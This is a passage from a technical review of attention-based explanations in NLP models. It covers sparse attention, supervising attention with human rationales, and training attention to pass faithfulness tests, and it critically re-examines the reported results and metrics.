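N is the number of all pairs, Nₐ the number of pairs that tie in attention, and N_g the number that tie in importance. Words with zero attention all tie with one another, but their gradients rarely do. Even if the nonzero weights ranked the important words perfectly, and every word with zero weight was less important than these, τ_b could not exceed

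√((N − Nₐ) / N)

For a 200-word text with 13 nonzero weights, N is 19,900 and Nₐ is 17,391, so the highest possible value is 0.36. For a 19-word sentence with three nonzero weights, the highest possible value is 0.55.

This ceiling affects their most surprising result. On IMDB, they found that the correlation between attention and word importance declined as they raised λ in sparsegen, and they infer that sparsity may make attention less faithful. But a higher λ produces more zeros, which lowers the ceiling. The correlation could decline even if attention always ranked the most important words perfectly. Without the number of nonzero weights at each λ, we cannot tell how much of the decline is due to the lower ceiling.

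When sparsemax replaced softmax, the correlation with word importance fell in only seven of the 12 comparisons and rose in the other five. The largest increase was for the LSTM on SST, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.45 despite the lower ceiling. The transformer's correlation with gradients fell on all three datasets.

### A result with the wrong sign

Even if individual hidden states mix many words, a model with sparse attention might still base its prediction on fewer words. To test this, Meister and colleagues again used gradients to measure each word's importance for the prediction. They calculated the entropy of these importance values and correlated it with the λ used to train each model.

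| | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

All six correlations are negative, so entropy falls as λ rises. A higher λ makes attention sparser, which implies that sparser attention concentrates importance on fewer words. Meister and colleagues conclude the opposite, that entropy increases with sparsity.

In the sparsegen formula, a larger λ encourages more sparsity, as Meister and colleagues also state. One sentence by Laha and colleagues reverses the limits by saying that the weights become uniform as λ approaches 1, but their equations and a later passage give the correct order.

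The additional results in the appendix don't resolve the contradiction. Meister and colleagues give the same correlations, interpretation and description of λ in the published conference version. Either the interpretation is wrong or something is wrong with the numbers, such as a reversed sign for λ in the code.

If the numbers are correct, they favour sparse attention and would be easy to explain. A word affects the prediction only through hidden states with nonzero weights, so when there are fewer of these states, the other words have fewer ways to affect the prediction.

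A rank correlation of −0.935 means that entropy fell quite consistently as λ rose, but the drop could still be small, because this statistic does not measure the size of an effect. Meister and colleagues report that entropy remained high in every setting. Their more modest conclusion, that sparse attention does not reduce the important words to a small set, therefore does not depend on the correlation's disputed sign.

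Later summaries can overstate the evidence against sparse attention. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that Meister and colleagues found that sparsity decreases plausibility. But Meister and colleagues did not ask people to judge any explanations. They made a different claim, that sparsity may make it "less plausible" that attention can explain a model's behaviour.

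### Explanation as a guessing game

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, had already evaluated sparse attention in another way. They treat an explanation as a message and ask whether the recipient can work out the model's decision from it. The game has three players:

- The classifier reads a text and predicts a label.
- The explainer selects some words from the text and sends them as an unordered set.
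- The layperson, who sees only these words, guesses what the classifier predicted.

In most of the experiments, the layperson is a linear model that ignores word order and is trained to reproduce the classifier's decisions from the messages. Treviso and Martins chose a simple model because a powerful one might guess correctly from bad explanations. The communication success rate is the percentage of texts for which the layperson's guess matches the classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

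The classifiers were bidirectional LSTMs with softmax, 1.5-entmax or sparsemax attention. For SNLI, the explainer selected words from the first sentence, and the layperson also saw the entire second sentence. The table gives success rates in percent, with the number of words per message in brackets. In the last column, each message contains every word with nonzero sparsemax attention, so the number in brackets is an average.

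| | Random | Gradient | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax | All nonzero sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (5) | 69.4 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 (2.6) |
| IMDB (10) | 67.3 | 86.3 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.2 (12.9) |
| AG News (10) | 92.4 | 96.5 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 95.9 | 95.9 (4.1) |
| Yelp (10) | 58.3 | 70.5 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.6 (23.9) |
| SNLI (4) | 75.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 82.0 (8.3) |

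The random, gradient and softmax columns all explain the same classifier. For that classifier, the words with the most attention were clearly better messages than random words or the words with the highest gradient scores. Treviso and Martins also tried an erasure method, which did almost as well as attention. But this method repeatedly removes the word with the most attention and reruns the classifier, so it isn't an independent alternative to attention.

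The softmax, 1.5-entmax and sparsemax columns cover explanations of different classifiers, and Treviso and Martins warn that the success rates are not comparable across columns. The sparsemax model's decisions on SNLI may simply be easier to guess.

A fairer way to compare the three kinds of attention is by how often the layperson guesses the true label. Messages from 1.5-entmax led to higher accuracy than those from softmax on all five datasets, though by less than a percentage point except on SNLI, where accuracy rose from 71.0% to 73.4%. Sparsemax did better than softmax on three datasets and worse on two. These accuracies measure how useful the selected words are for the task, which isn't quite the same as how well they explain the model.

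The clearer benefit of sparse attention is that nobody has to choose how many words to put in the message. Sending every word with nonzero sparsemax attention worked about as well as sending a fixed number, and the message length adapted to the text.

The game also worked for translation from English into German, where the layperson had to guess the next German word from the translation so far and some words of the English sentence. With no English words, the success rate was about 22%. Adding one word chosen by attention raised it to 62–63%, whichever of the three functions produced the weights, while a word chosen by gradients raised it only to 35%.

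Treviso and Martins then replaced the simple model with people. Two annotators saw shuffled words from 200 IMDB reviews, and two others saw shuffled words from 200 SNLI examples.

| People's success rate (%) | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.5 | 65.8 |
| Softmax | 89.3 | 72.0 |
| 1.5-entmax | 89.3 | 70.0 |
| Sparsemax | 89.0 | 68.3 |
| All nonzero 1.5-entmax | 86.5 | 75.3 |
| All nonzero sparsemax | 87.8 | 72.3 |

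When messages were the same length, sparse attention was no better for people than softmax. On SNLI, sending all the words with nonzero attention helped, but these messages were two to three times as long. On IMDB, the longer messages did slightly worse.

### Why both studies can be right

Meister and colleagues test whether the words with high attention are the ones that influenced the prediction, while Treviso and Martins test whether those words are enough for someone else to guess the prediction. Treviso and Martins describe their test as a criterion of plausibility.

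In the earlier biography example, a model predicts "nurse" because of the word "she". An explainer that sends "patients" and "ward" would succeed at the game, although the model relied on neither word. But a faithful message containing only "she" might fail with a human listener, though a trained layperson could learn the association.

Treviso and Martins accept that the success rate does not capture the quality of an explanation, and one of their experiments shows why. They trained an explainer model and a layperson model together, varying how often the explainer had access to the classifier's decision during training. When it always had access, the pair matched the classifier's decision on 99.9% of IMDB validation reviews, but the explainer used a much narrower range of words. The entropy of its word choices was 3.7, compared with 6.2 when it never had access and about 9.4 for softmax attention.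 The two models could succeed by using a few words as signals for each label.

Still, the game tests something that permutation and erasure of hidden states miss, because the layperson sees actual words. If attention had regularly landed on an irrelevant neighbour, such as "plot" in "awful plot", the messages should have been much less useful. On IMDB, ten words chosen by sparsemax attention led to a success rate of 93%, compared with 67% for ten random words and the softmax classifier. The highlighted words therefore reveal a lot about the label, even though Meister and colleagues found that hidden states can mix in many other words.

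Treviso and Martins' classifiers encode the full text before selecting hidden states, so a word with zero attention can still influence the prediction through the hidden states of other words. Their description of sparse attention as more faithful by construction would be justified if the model selected words before encoding them and based its prediction only on those words.

The studies also treat gradients differently. Meister and colleagues use them to measure which words mattered, but in the game they are one of the weaker explanations. Treviso and Martins suggest that the words where small changes affect the output most are not always the most informative. If so, attention and gradients may disagree partly because gradients are an imperfect measure of which words mattered. Testing on texts where the relevant segment is known in advance would avoid relying on either measure.

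### Accuracy with sparse attention

In classification, switching from softmax to sparse attention made little difference to accuracy. The table gives the test accuracies in percent.

| | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (Martins and Astudillo) | 82.08 | – | 82.20 |
| SNLI (Treviso and Martins) | 78.34 | 79.20 | 78.78 |
| SST | 86.16 | 86.11 | 86.27 |
| IMDB | 91.79 | 91.72 | 91.52 |
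| AG News | 96.28 | 96.30 | 96.37 |
| Yelp | 75.80 | 75.72 | 75.72 |

The last four rows come from Treviso and Martins. The largest loss of accuracy in the table is 0.27 points, for sparsemax on IMDB. Treviso and Martins also trained two models that first select words and then classify the text using only those words, but their accuracy on SST was lower, at 82.0% and 84.1%. Meister and colleagues do not compare accuracy under softmax and sparse attention, so their experiments don't show how sparsity affected accuracy.

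Peters and colleagues tested sparse attention on tasks where the model produces text. In translation, 1.5-entmax had the highest BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, in all six combinations of language and direction. From English to German, it scored 22.4, compared with 21.9 for softmax and 20.8 for sparsemax. Each model also used its attention function to choose output words, so the gain isn't due to attention alone. When they varied only the attention for German to English, sparser attention improved accuracy very slightly.

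The loss was clearer in a task where the model has to inflect words, such as turning "draw" into "drawn". With large training sets and a softmax output layer, accuracy fell from 93.2% with softmax attention to 92.3% with 1.5-entmax and 91.0% with sparsemax. With a sparse output layer, the choice of attention changed accuracy by at most about 0.4 points.

Researchers have since used sparse attention in transformers. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) reports no loss of translation quality with entmax. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, covers more recent methods for training transformers with sparse attention.

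## What does training attention on human rationales achieve?

Another method, supervised attention, trains the model on words that annotators have marked as justifying each label. A second loss pulls the attention weights towards those words, which usually makes heat maps look much more like the annotators' marks. Accuracy changes little, though it sometimes rises on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Training attention on human rationales does not necessarily make attention maps faithful. In a direct test on a transformer, supervising the top layer's attention hardly changed which words the prediction depended on. Supervision that reached all the layers did change this, but it lowered accuracy.

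### From marked words to a second loss

Suppose a biography with the label "nurse" reads "She cares for patients daily", and an annotator marks "cares" and "patients". If the annotator marks k words, each gets a target weight of 1/k and the others get zero. Training then minimizes

L = −log p(y | x) + λ L_att

where λ sets the weight of the attention loss L_att. If dₜ is the target weight at position t, the usual choices for L_att are

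cross-entropy: −Σₜ dₜ log αₜ

KL divergence: Σₜ dₜ log(dₜ/αₜ)

squared error: Σₜ (αₜ − dₜ)²

Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by a number that depends on the target, not the model, so they have the same effect on training.

Suppose the model relies on "She", and its attention shows this. The table gives its weights before and after supervision.

| | She | cares | for | patients | daily |
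|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Attention before | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Attention after | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The KL divergence falls from 1.26 to 0.16, and the squared error from 0.52 to 0.02.

The losses pull on the scores uₜ in different ways. For cross-entropy and KL divergence, the derivative with respect to uₜ is αₜ − dₜ. Training therefore pushes the score of "She" down with a strength of 0.5 and the score of "cares" up with a strength of 0.4. For squared error, the derivative is

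2αₜ [(αₜ − dₜ) − Σₛ αₛ(αₛ − dₛ)]

and the pull on "cares" is only 0.11. Because of the factor αₜ, squared error hardly moves a marked word that starts with almost no attention, while cross-entropy still pulls it strongly.

The loss weight λ determines which of the two goals training favours when they conflict. Suppose the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.95 with its original attention. Moving the attention while keeping the same hidden states lowers that probability to 0.70, because the hidden state for "She" then gets only 5% of the weight. With KL divergence and λ = 0.1, the move raises the total loss from 0.18 to 0.37, so training favours keeping the attention on "She". With λ = 1, the move lowers the total loss from 1.31 to 0.52, so training favours moving it.

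However, training also changes the encoder, which changes the hidden states. More than one such change can bring the label loss back down.

### Choosing weights to supervise in a transformer

An LSTM classifier with one attention layer has a single set of weights to supervise, whereas a transformer has a separate set for every attention head. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each head computes weights from every position to all the others.

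To classify a text, BERT puts a special token at the start and predicts the label from that token's final hidden state. Researchers therefore supervise the attention weights from this token to the words, usually in the last layer. They differ in how many heads they supervise.

### Early studies

In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) tried to help models with little training data. Their model learned to convert human rationales into graded attention weights in domains with plenty of data, then applied the same conversion in a new domain. This reduced errors by over 15% on average.

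*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) gives evidence that training attention on human rationales makes its explanations more plausible. Human judges rated supervised attention above ordinary attention, which did better than a random baseline.

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) also tested faithfulness. Its LSTM predicted how one person or thing in a sentence feels about or affects another. In "I respect my collaborator", for example, the word marked as the rationale is "respect". Supervising attention with KL divergence improved performance by four to eight points, and a small number of rationales produced half the gain.

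The faithfulness test masked each word in turn to find the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. It then counted how many words a reader would have to check, from highest attention to lowest, before reaching that word. Ordinary attention did badly on one of the two datasets, and training attention on short, precise human rationales corrected this.

Masking words gives better evidence than agreement with annotators, because it changes the input. But only a few words matter in most of these sentences, and in one dataset the rationales average fewer than two words. If the annotator marked the word that decides the prediction, attention can be both plausible and faithful. It is harder for attention to be both when a model relies on words no annotator would mark.

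### Hate speech detection

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For the hateful and offensive posts, two or three annotators also marked the words that justified the label. The paper used these marks to supervise attention in a bidirectional LSTM and in the last layer of BERT, with a cross-entropy loss. For normal posts, the target was equal attention to every word.

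*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) used the same posts but supervised only one attention head, in the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, and only for hateful and offensive posts. Its squared-error loss compares the attention weights with a mask that has a 1 for every marked word. The weights add up to 1, so they cannot match several 1s, but the loss is still lowest when the marked words share all the attention equally.

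The table includes three measures of plausibility. IoU F1 counts a rationale as correct if it overlaps with the human one by more than half. Token F1 scores the highlighted words one by one. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, needs no cut-off and measures how well attention ranks the words humans marked above the rest.

| | Accuracy | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
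|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary attention | 62.1% | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, supervised | 62.9% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| BERT, ordinary attention | 69.0% | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| BERT, supervised by Mathew and colleagues | 69.8% | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| BERT, supervised by Eilertsen and colleagues | 69.6% | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.01 |

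Accuracy rose by less than a point in every case. Supervision made the LSTM's attention clearly more plausible, but in Mathew and colleagues' experiments it made BERT's attention less plausible. They note the drop but don't explain it. They had chosen the loss weight that gave the best classification performance, not the best explanations.

Eilertsen and colleagues describe their method as 2.4 times better at explanation, based on an IoU F1 of 0.54 against 0.22 for the supervised LSTM. This advantage depends on how each method selects the words to highlight. Their attention ranks the words people marked slightly worse than ordinary BERT's does when measured by AUPRC, and much worse than the supervised LSTM's.

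Supervising attention did little to improve the faithfulness scores. Comprehensiveness did not improve for the LSTM and fell slightly for BERT, so removing the highlighted words affected the supervised BERT models less. Sufficiency got worse in both of the earlier supervised models and improved only in Eilertsen and colleagues' model, which was slightly more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the full post.

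Their experiments with the loss weight show how easily attention can move:

| Loss weight | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, averaged over the labels | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Correlation of attention with the marks | −0.08 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Training made attention follow the annotators' marks fairly closely, which it had not done before, while F1 barely changed. Results were similar for any of the 12 heads in the layer, with IoU F1 between 0.53 and 0.55. If any one of 144 heads can learn to match the marks with almost no change in F1, the prediction probably does not depend much on that head.

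One example that supports this is a post that uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way, which the model correctly labels normal. The supervised head gives 99% of its attention to the slur. Eilertsen and colleagues see this as attention to a relevant word in context, but the slur is the strongest evidence in the post against the predicted label. The head may have learned to find words that annotators tend to mark, whatever the model predicts.

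Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, applied the method to 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments. Their annotators marked words that express a moral judgement, such as an accusation of cheating or betrayal. With BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, supervising attention raised hate speech accuracy from 90.3% to 91.1% and token F1 from 0.85 to 0.90. Sufficiency improved from 0.07 to 0.04, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.17 to 0.15. On the task of naming the moral category, comprehensiveness rose from 0.85 to 0.91 and sufficiency stayed about the same.

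Plausibility scores like these are hard to compare across papers. BERTimbau's ordinary attention has a token F1 of 0.85 here. On the same comments, Eilertsen and colleagues report 0.00 for BERTimbau without supervision, but they used a different head and compared the attention with marks for hate speech instead of moral judgements.

### Natural language inference

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) tried to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data. Models trained on SNLI often learn to guess the label from the second sentence, the hypothesis, without properly using the first, the premise. Stacey and colleagues hoped that training attention on human explanations would discourage this.

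The training data came from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators marked important words and wrote a short explanation of each label. The target attention weights combined the marked words with the words in the explanation. Each attention head in BERT's last layer was first tried separately, and the best three were then supervised with a squared-error loss. Supervising all 12 heads also helped, but less, perhaps because the heads have different functions.

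The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 25 training runs. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test examples that a model given only the hypothesis gets wrong. The last four datasets come from outside SNLI.

| | Ordinary BERT | Supervised BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as its training data | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 72.5 | 73.4 |
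| HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 |

The gains are small but mostly reliable. The exceptions are ANLI, where accuracy did not improve, and HANS, where the gain is no longer significant after correcting for testing on seven datasets. With DeBERTa, a stronger transformer, SNLI accuracy rose only from 92.6% to 92.7%.

As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights within each sentence. Accuracy fell below that of ordinary BERT, to 89.5% on SNLI and 78.8% on SNLI-hard. The gains therefore depended on which words people had marked and did not come merely from restricting the attention weights.

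The supervised heads also became more plausible. When Stacey and colleagues used a threshold on the weights to predict which words the annotators had marked, F1 was 57% for premises and 69% for hypotheses, compared with nearly zero and 50% for the same heads without supervision. But Stacey and colleagues did not delete words to check whether those with high attention were responsible for the predictions.

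### Results across more tasks

The gains on SNLI do not generalize to every task. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) supervised attention in the last layer of four small transformers on 14 versions of tasks such as sentiment analysis, argument detection and finding names. Supervision raised average F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. Confidence intervals based on three training runs supported about ten of these improvements, half of them for BERT.

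The most promising result was for recognizing arguments on topics absent from the training data, where supervising attention improved BERT's F1 by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The other three models did not benefit in this way, so the gain may depend as much on the model as on the human rationales.

Kamp and colleagues also asked whether sufficiency could predict when rationales would help. They expected rationales that nearly suffice on their own to be the most useful in training, but found no reliable relationship. They calculated sufficiency for the annotators' rationales, not for words highlighted by attention, so these scores do not measure whether supervised attention is faithful.

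They even found that the model tended to predict correctly more often on the texts with the highest scores, where the words outside the rationale contributed most. The way the score is calculated may partly explain this result. In their illustration, they calculate it from the probability of the correct label. If they do so throughout, a text can score 0.6 only if the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, so its prediction must be right. With two labels, the prediction for a text that scores −0.6 must be wrong.

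### Do the targets have to come from people?

Human rationales are expensive to collect, so Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues compared human supervision with two cheaper methods in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025). They used bidirectional LSTMs on e-SNLI, HateXplain and a set of Yelp reviews with human-marked words.

The least demanding method penalizes the entropy of the attention weights, which concentrates them on fewer words without setting a target. The second method sets target weights with a rule. For classification, the rule gives more weight to nouns, verbs and adjectives that annotators often mark. For e-SNLI, it gives more weight to words similar in meaning to those in the other sentence. Nguyen and colleagues call this semi-supervision, and they use KL divergence to bring the attention weights closer to the target.

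For human supervision, they found that pulling directly on the attention weights did not work. They turned each score into a separate number between 0 and 1, bₜ = σ(uₜ), and compared these numbers with the marks mₜ, which are 1 for marked words and 0 for others:

J = Σₜ bₜmₜ / (Σₜ bₜ + Σₜ mₜ − Σₜ bₜmₜ)

J is the overlap divided by the union. Several words can have a bₜ close to 1, so these values can match several marked words at once. The paper gives J as the loss, but minimizing J would push attention away from the marked words. Since plausibility improved, the experiments presumably minimized 1 − J. The classifier and the heat map still used softmax weights.

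Human supervision and the entropy penalty made attention more plausible on all three datasets, but the penalty's results were sensitive to its strength. On e-SNLI, a strong penalty lowered the F-score from 0.815 to about 0.793 and, in one example, left attention only on "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis.

Semi-supervision hurt performance less than direct human supervision did. It also made attention more plausible than direct supervision did on the Yelp reviews, but had little effect on HateXplain. The same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another, and a rule based on word frequency treats both uses the same way. The rule also still needs some human annotations to calculate the frequencies.

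Nguyen and colleagues found that attention was harder to align with human rationales, and so less plausible, when the encoder had three or five LSTM layers instead of one. This held for every method they used. They measured plausibility and classification performance but not faithfulness, so their comparison does not show which method explains the model most faithfully.

### What annotators are asked to mark

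On e-SNLI, human supervision lowered the F-score. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, first presented in 2021, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) attribute this to the instructions given to annotators, who had to concentrate on the less obvious words and leave out parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats. The annotators marked only about 18% of the words.

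Those instructions suit human readers but may not suit a model. To decide that "Two children are laying on a rug" implies "Two children are on a rug", a model has to use the fact that both sentences mention children and a rug. A faithful attention map would highlight these words, but the annotators were told to skip them. An LSTM with a single attention layer may therefore be unable to both match the annotators' marks and do the task well. Stacey and colleagues supervised only three of BERT's many attention heads and added words from the written explanations, which may be why their model's accuracy rose on the same data.

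Annotators also disagree about which words to mark. In HateXplain, the average overlap between two annotators' marks was 0.54, measured as the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked. Mathew and colleagues give 0.36 for random choices of five words. This baseline seems high, since two such choices from a post of average length, about 23 words, would overlap by only about 0.13. A large number of short posts could explain the difference.

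There are several ways to turn conflicting marks into one target. Mathew and colleagues take the share vₜ of annotators who marked word t and apply a softmax with a temperature τ:

dₜ = exp(vₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(vₛ/τ)

Suppose all three annotators mark "patients" and one also marks "cares". With τ = 1, "patients" gets only 0.38, "cares" gets 0.20, and each unmarked word still gets 0.14. With τ = 0.2, "patients" gets 0.95 and "cares" gets 0.03. A low temperature gives a clear target but puts almost no weight on words that only a minority of annotators marked.

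Eilertsen and colleagues keep a word if at least half the annotators marked it, while Vargas and colleagues use only the first annotator's marks. When Kamp and colleagues compared targets on HateXplain, training in most cases benefited more from including every word that any annotator had marked than from including only the words they had all marked, so the disputed words apparently contain useful information about the label.

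Disagreement over labels is another problem. Two researchers working with Eilertsen and colleagues reviewed the model's 597 test errors and judged 335 of the labels questionable. Excluding these posts raised accuracy from 70% to 81%, but removing only posts that the model got wrong is bound to raise accuracy.

Collecting human rationales takes many people. For HateXplain, 621 workers took part in a trial round and 253 went on to the main task. Eilertsen and colleagues, and Vargas and colleagues, both describe this effort as an obstacle to using the method in new languages and domains. Zhong and colleagues' result suggests that a small set of rationales may be enough, at least when they are short and precise.

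### Attention on the marked words, information from elsewhere

Even perfect human rationales do not guarantee faithful attention. In the biography example, the model relied on "She", and its original heat map showed this. Moving attention weight to "cares" and "patients" lowers the attention loss, but the model can keep relying on the pronoun if the encoder copies information about "She" into the hidden states for those two words.

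The probability of "nurse" then returns to 0.95. At λ = 1, the total loss drops to 0.22, compared with 0.52 when the hidden states stayed the same. Training can reach this low loss without making the model use the marked words. The heat map has become more plausible but less faithful, and neither loss penalizes the drop in faithfulness.

As in the "awful plot" example, tests on the hidden states would not reveal it, but replacing "She" with "He" would. Pruthi and colleagues had already shown that training can also do the opposite, moving attention away from words a model still uses, with little change in accuracy.

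Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether training attention on human rationales makes a model rely on the words in those rationales. They trained BigBird, a transformer, on SST, with rationales derived from the dataset's sentiment labels for phrases. They supervised the average attention of the top layer's heads, then checked whether measures of word importance outside the training loss had also moved towards the rationales, as they should have if the model had come to rely on those words.

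The other measures include attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to trace them back to the input, input-times-gradient, and DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the network. Ferreira and colleagues also trained models on rollout instead of top-layer attention. In a stricter version, they required the attention loss to stay close to its lowest possible value.

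The importance scores in the table are the percent chance that a measure ranks a rationale word above another word, so a random ranking would score 50. The last two columns give F1 on SST and on a separate set of film reviews.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient | DecompX | SST | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
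| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Top-layer attention, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Rollout, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

Supervising the top layer more than doubled that layer's score and left the other three measures almost unchanged. A further measure, ALTI, rose from 59.0 to 64.5. When Ferreira and colleagues looked at the layers one by one, only the top layer's attention had become more plausible. The lower layers have already mixed information from all the words before it reaches the top layer, so the top layer can shift its attention without greatly changing what the classifier receives.

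The average F1 on film reviews rose mainly because fewer of the 15 training runs turned out badly. The increase is not good evidence that the model learned to use better words, because the other measures did not change and, across models, agreement with the rationales did not predict F1 on new data.

### When supervision changes the model

Strict supervision of rollout changed what the model relied on. Every measure moved closer to the human rationales, including those that were not part of the loss. Rollout depends on all the layers, so a rollout target is harder to meet by changing the top layer alone. But F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST and by between one and three points on the four sets of reviews from other sources. When Ferreira and colleagues applied strict supervision to the gradient measure instead, F1 on the film reviews fell to 75.8 and varied widely between runs.

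These experiments cover one model and one task, where ordinary training already gives an F1 of 94. The rationales may also leave out words that help with classification, and forcing the model to ignore those words would lower its score.

On other tasks, supervising the top layer may also affect lower layers. When Stacey and colleagues supervised three heads in the last layer, the share of attention on the premise in the layer below rose from 31% to 55%. Together with the higher accuracy on SNLI-hard, this suggests that the model made more use of the premise. It does not show that the model used the words the annotators marked, or that the attention weights rank words by their effect.

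One could test the first point by deleting the same human-marked words from the texts given to an ordinary model and a supervised one, then comparing the models' average comprehensiveness. A higher score for the supervised model would mean that it relies more on the marked words. Replacing "She" with "He" in the texts given to both models would show whether supervision had also reduced reliance on an unwanted cue.

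Testing whether attention is faithful requires another comparison, within the supervised model, between deleting words in order of attention and deleting them in random order. The comprehensiveness scores from the hate speech studies are poor evidence on either question. The studies test each model on the words that its own attention highlights, so a change in the score may come from the model, the choice of words, or both.

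## Can attention be trained to pass faithfulness tests directly?

Faithfulness tests produce a score, so researchers can train a model to improve that score without asking anyone to mark words. This works in a narrow sense. A translation model trained to react to changes in its attention weights reacted to them much more often, and its translations got slightly better. Transformers trained on other automatic scores also improved on those scores, though some lost up to ten points of accuracy.

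However, a good score on a faithfulness test is weaker evidence if the model was trained to pass that test. The model may have learned to pass it without its attention explaining any more than before. The most informative results therefore come from tests that were not part of the training loss, and only some of the studies include one.

### Translation under altered attention

A translation model produces one word at a time. At each step, it computes new attention weights over the source sentence and combines the resulting context vector with the state of its decoder, the part that produces the translation. The decoder state represents the words produced so far, so the model can sometimes predict the next word with little information from the source.

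Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often an LSTM model translating German into English still produces the same word when its attention weights are changed. For each output word, they tried removing the highest weight, giving every position the same weight, and shuffling the weights so that a different position had the highest one. At least one of these changes left the word the same for 68% of function words, such as "the" and "of", and for 21% of content words.

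In one example, the model translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" even after the attention had moved to "alle", the German for "all". The model still produced the end-of-sentence marker in 94% of cases, so an attention map is little help in working out why a translation stopped too early. But the model did need something from the source, because when Moradi and colleagues set all the weights to zero, it kept none of the content words and, of the tokens counted as function words, only commas.

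### Penalizing an unchanged translation

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned the same three alterations into a training loss. The model first chooses a word ŷ using its own attention weights. It then repeats the step with altered weights αₖ′, and the loss includes the probability that ŷ still receives:

L = −log p(y | x) + Σₖ λₖ log p(ŷ | x, αₖ′)

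Here y is the correct word and k runs over the three alterations. The second term has a plus sign, so training lowers the probability of ŷ when the attention is wrong. The weights λₖ were 0.5 for removal, 0.375 for equal weights and 0.125 for shuffling.

Suppose the model chooses "century" and still gives the word a probability of 0.80 after its highest attention weight is removed. The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.22. If training lowers the probability after removal to 0.10, the logarithm becomes −2.30 and the loss falls by about 1.04. Without a limit, the model could keep lowering the loss by pushing the probability towards zero. Moradi and colleagues therefore stopped the reward once the logarithm reached −2.5, a probability of about 0.08. They also had to train the model in the ordinary way first, because it learned poorly when both goals applied from the start.

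The table shows the percentage of output words that changed in each test for Czech-to-English translation, first for content words and then for function words. In the shuffling test, a word counts as changed if any of several shuffles changes it.

| Trained on | Highest weight removed | Equal weights | Shuffled weights | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 83, 46 | 90, 48 | 94, 64 | 78, 33 |
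| Removal | 91, 84 | 93, 87 | 98, 95 | 86, 74 |
| Equal weights | 84, 56 | 98, 98 | 97, 91 | 83, 54 |
| Shuffling | 86, 74 | 95, 97 | 96, 98 | 83, 71 |
| All three | 91, 83 | 99, 98 | 98, 98 | 89, 82 |

In German-to-English translation, training on all three tests raised the figures in the last column from 76 to 89 for content words and from 32 to 86 for function words.

Translation quality rose slightly. Over three training runs, the average BLEU score went from 19.7 to 20.4 for Czech and from 24.9 to 25.2 for German, even though the ordinary models got extra training to make the comparison fair. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the loss keeps the decoder from relying too much on its own predictions. They selected the models in the table differently, taking the version with the best faithfulness score among those within 0.5 BLEU of the highest validation score.

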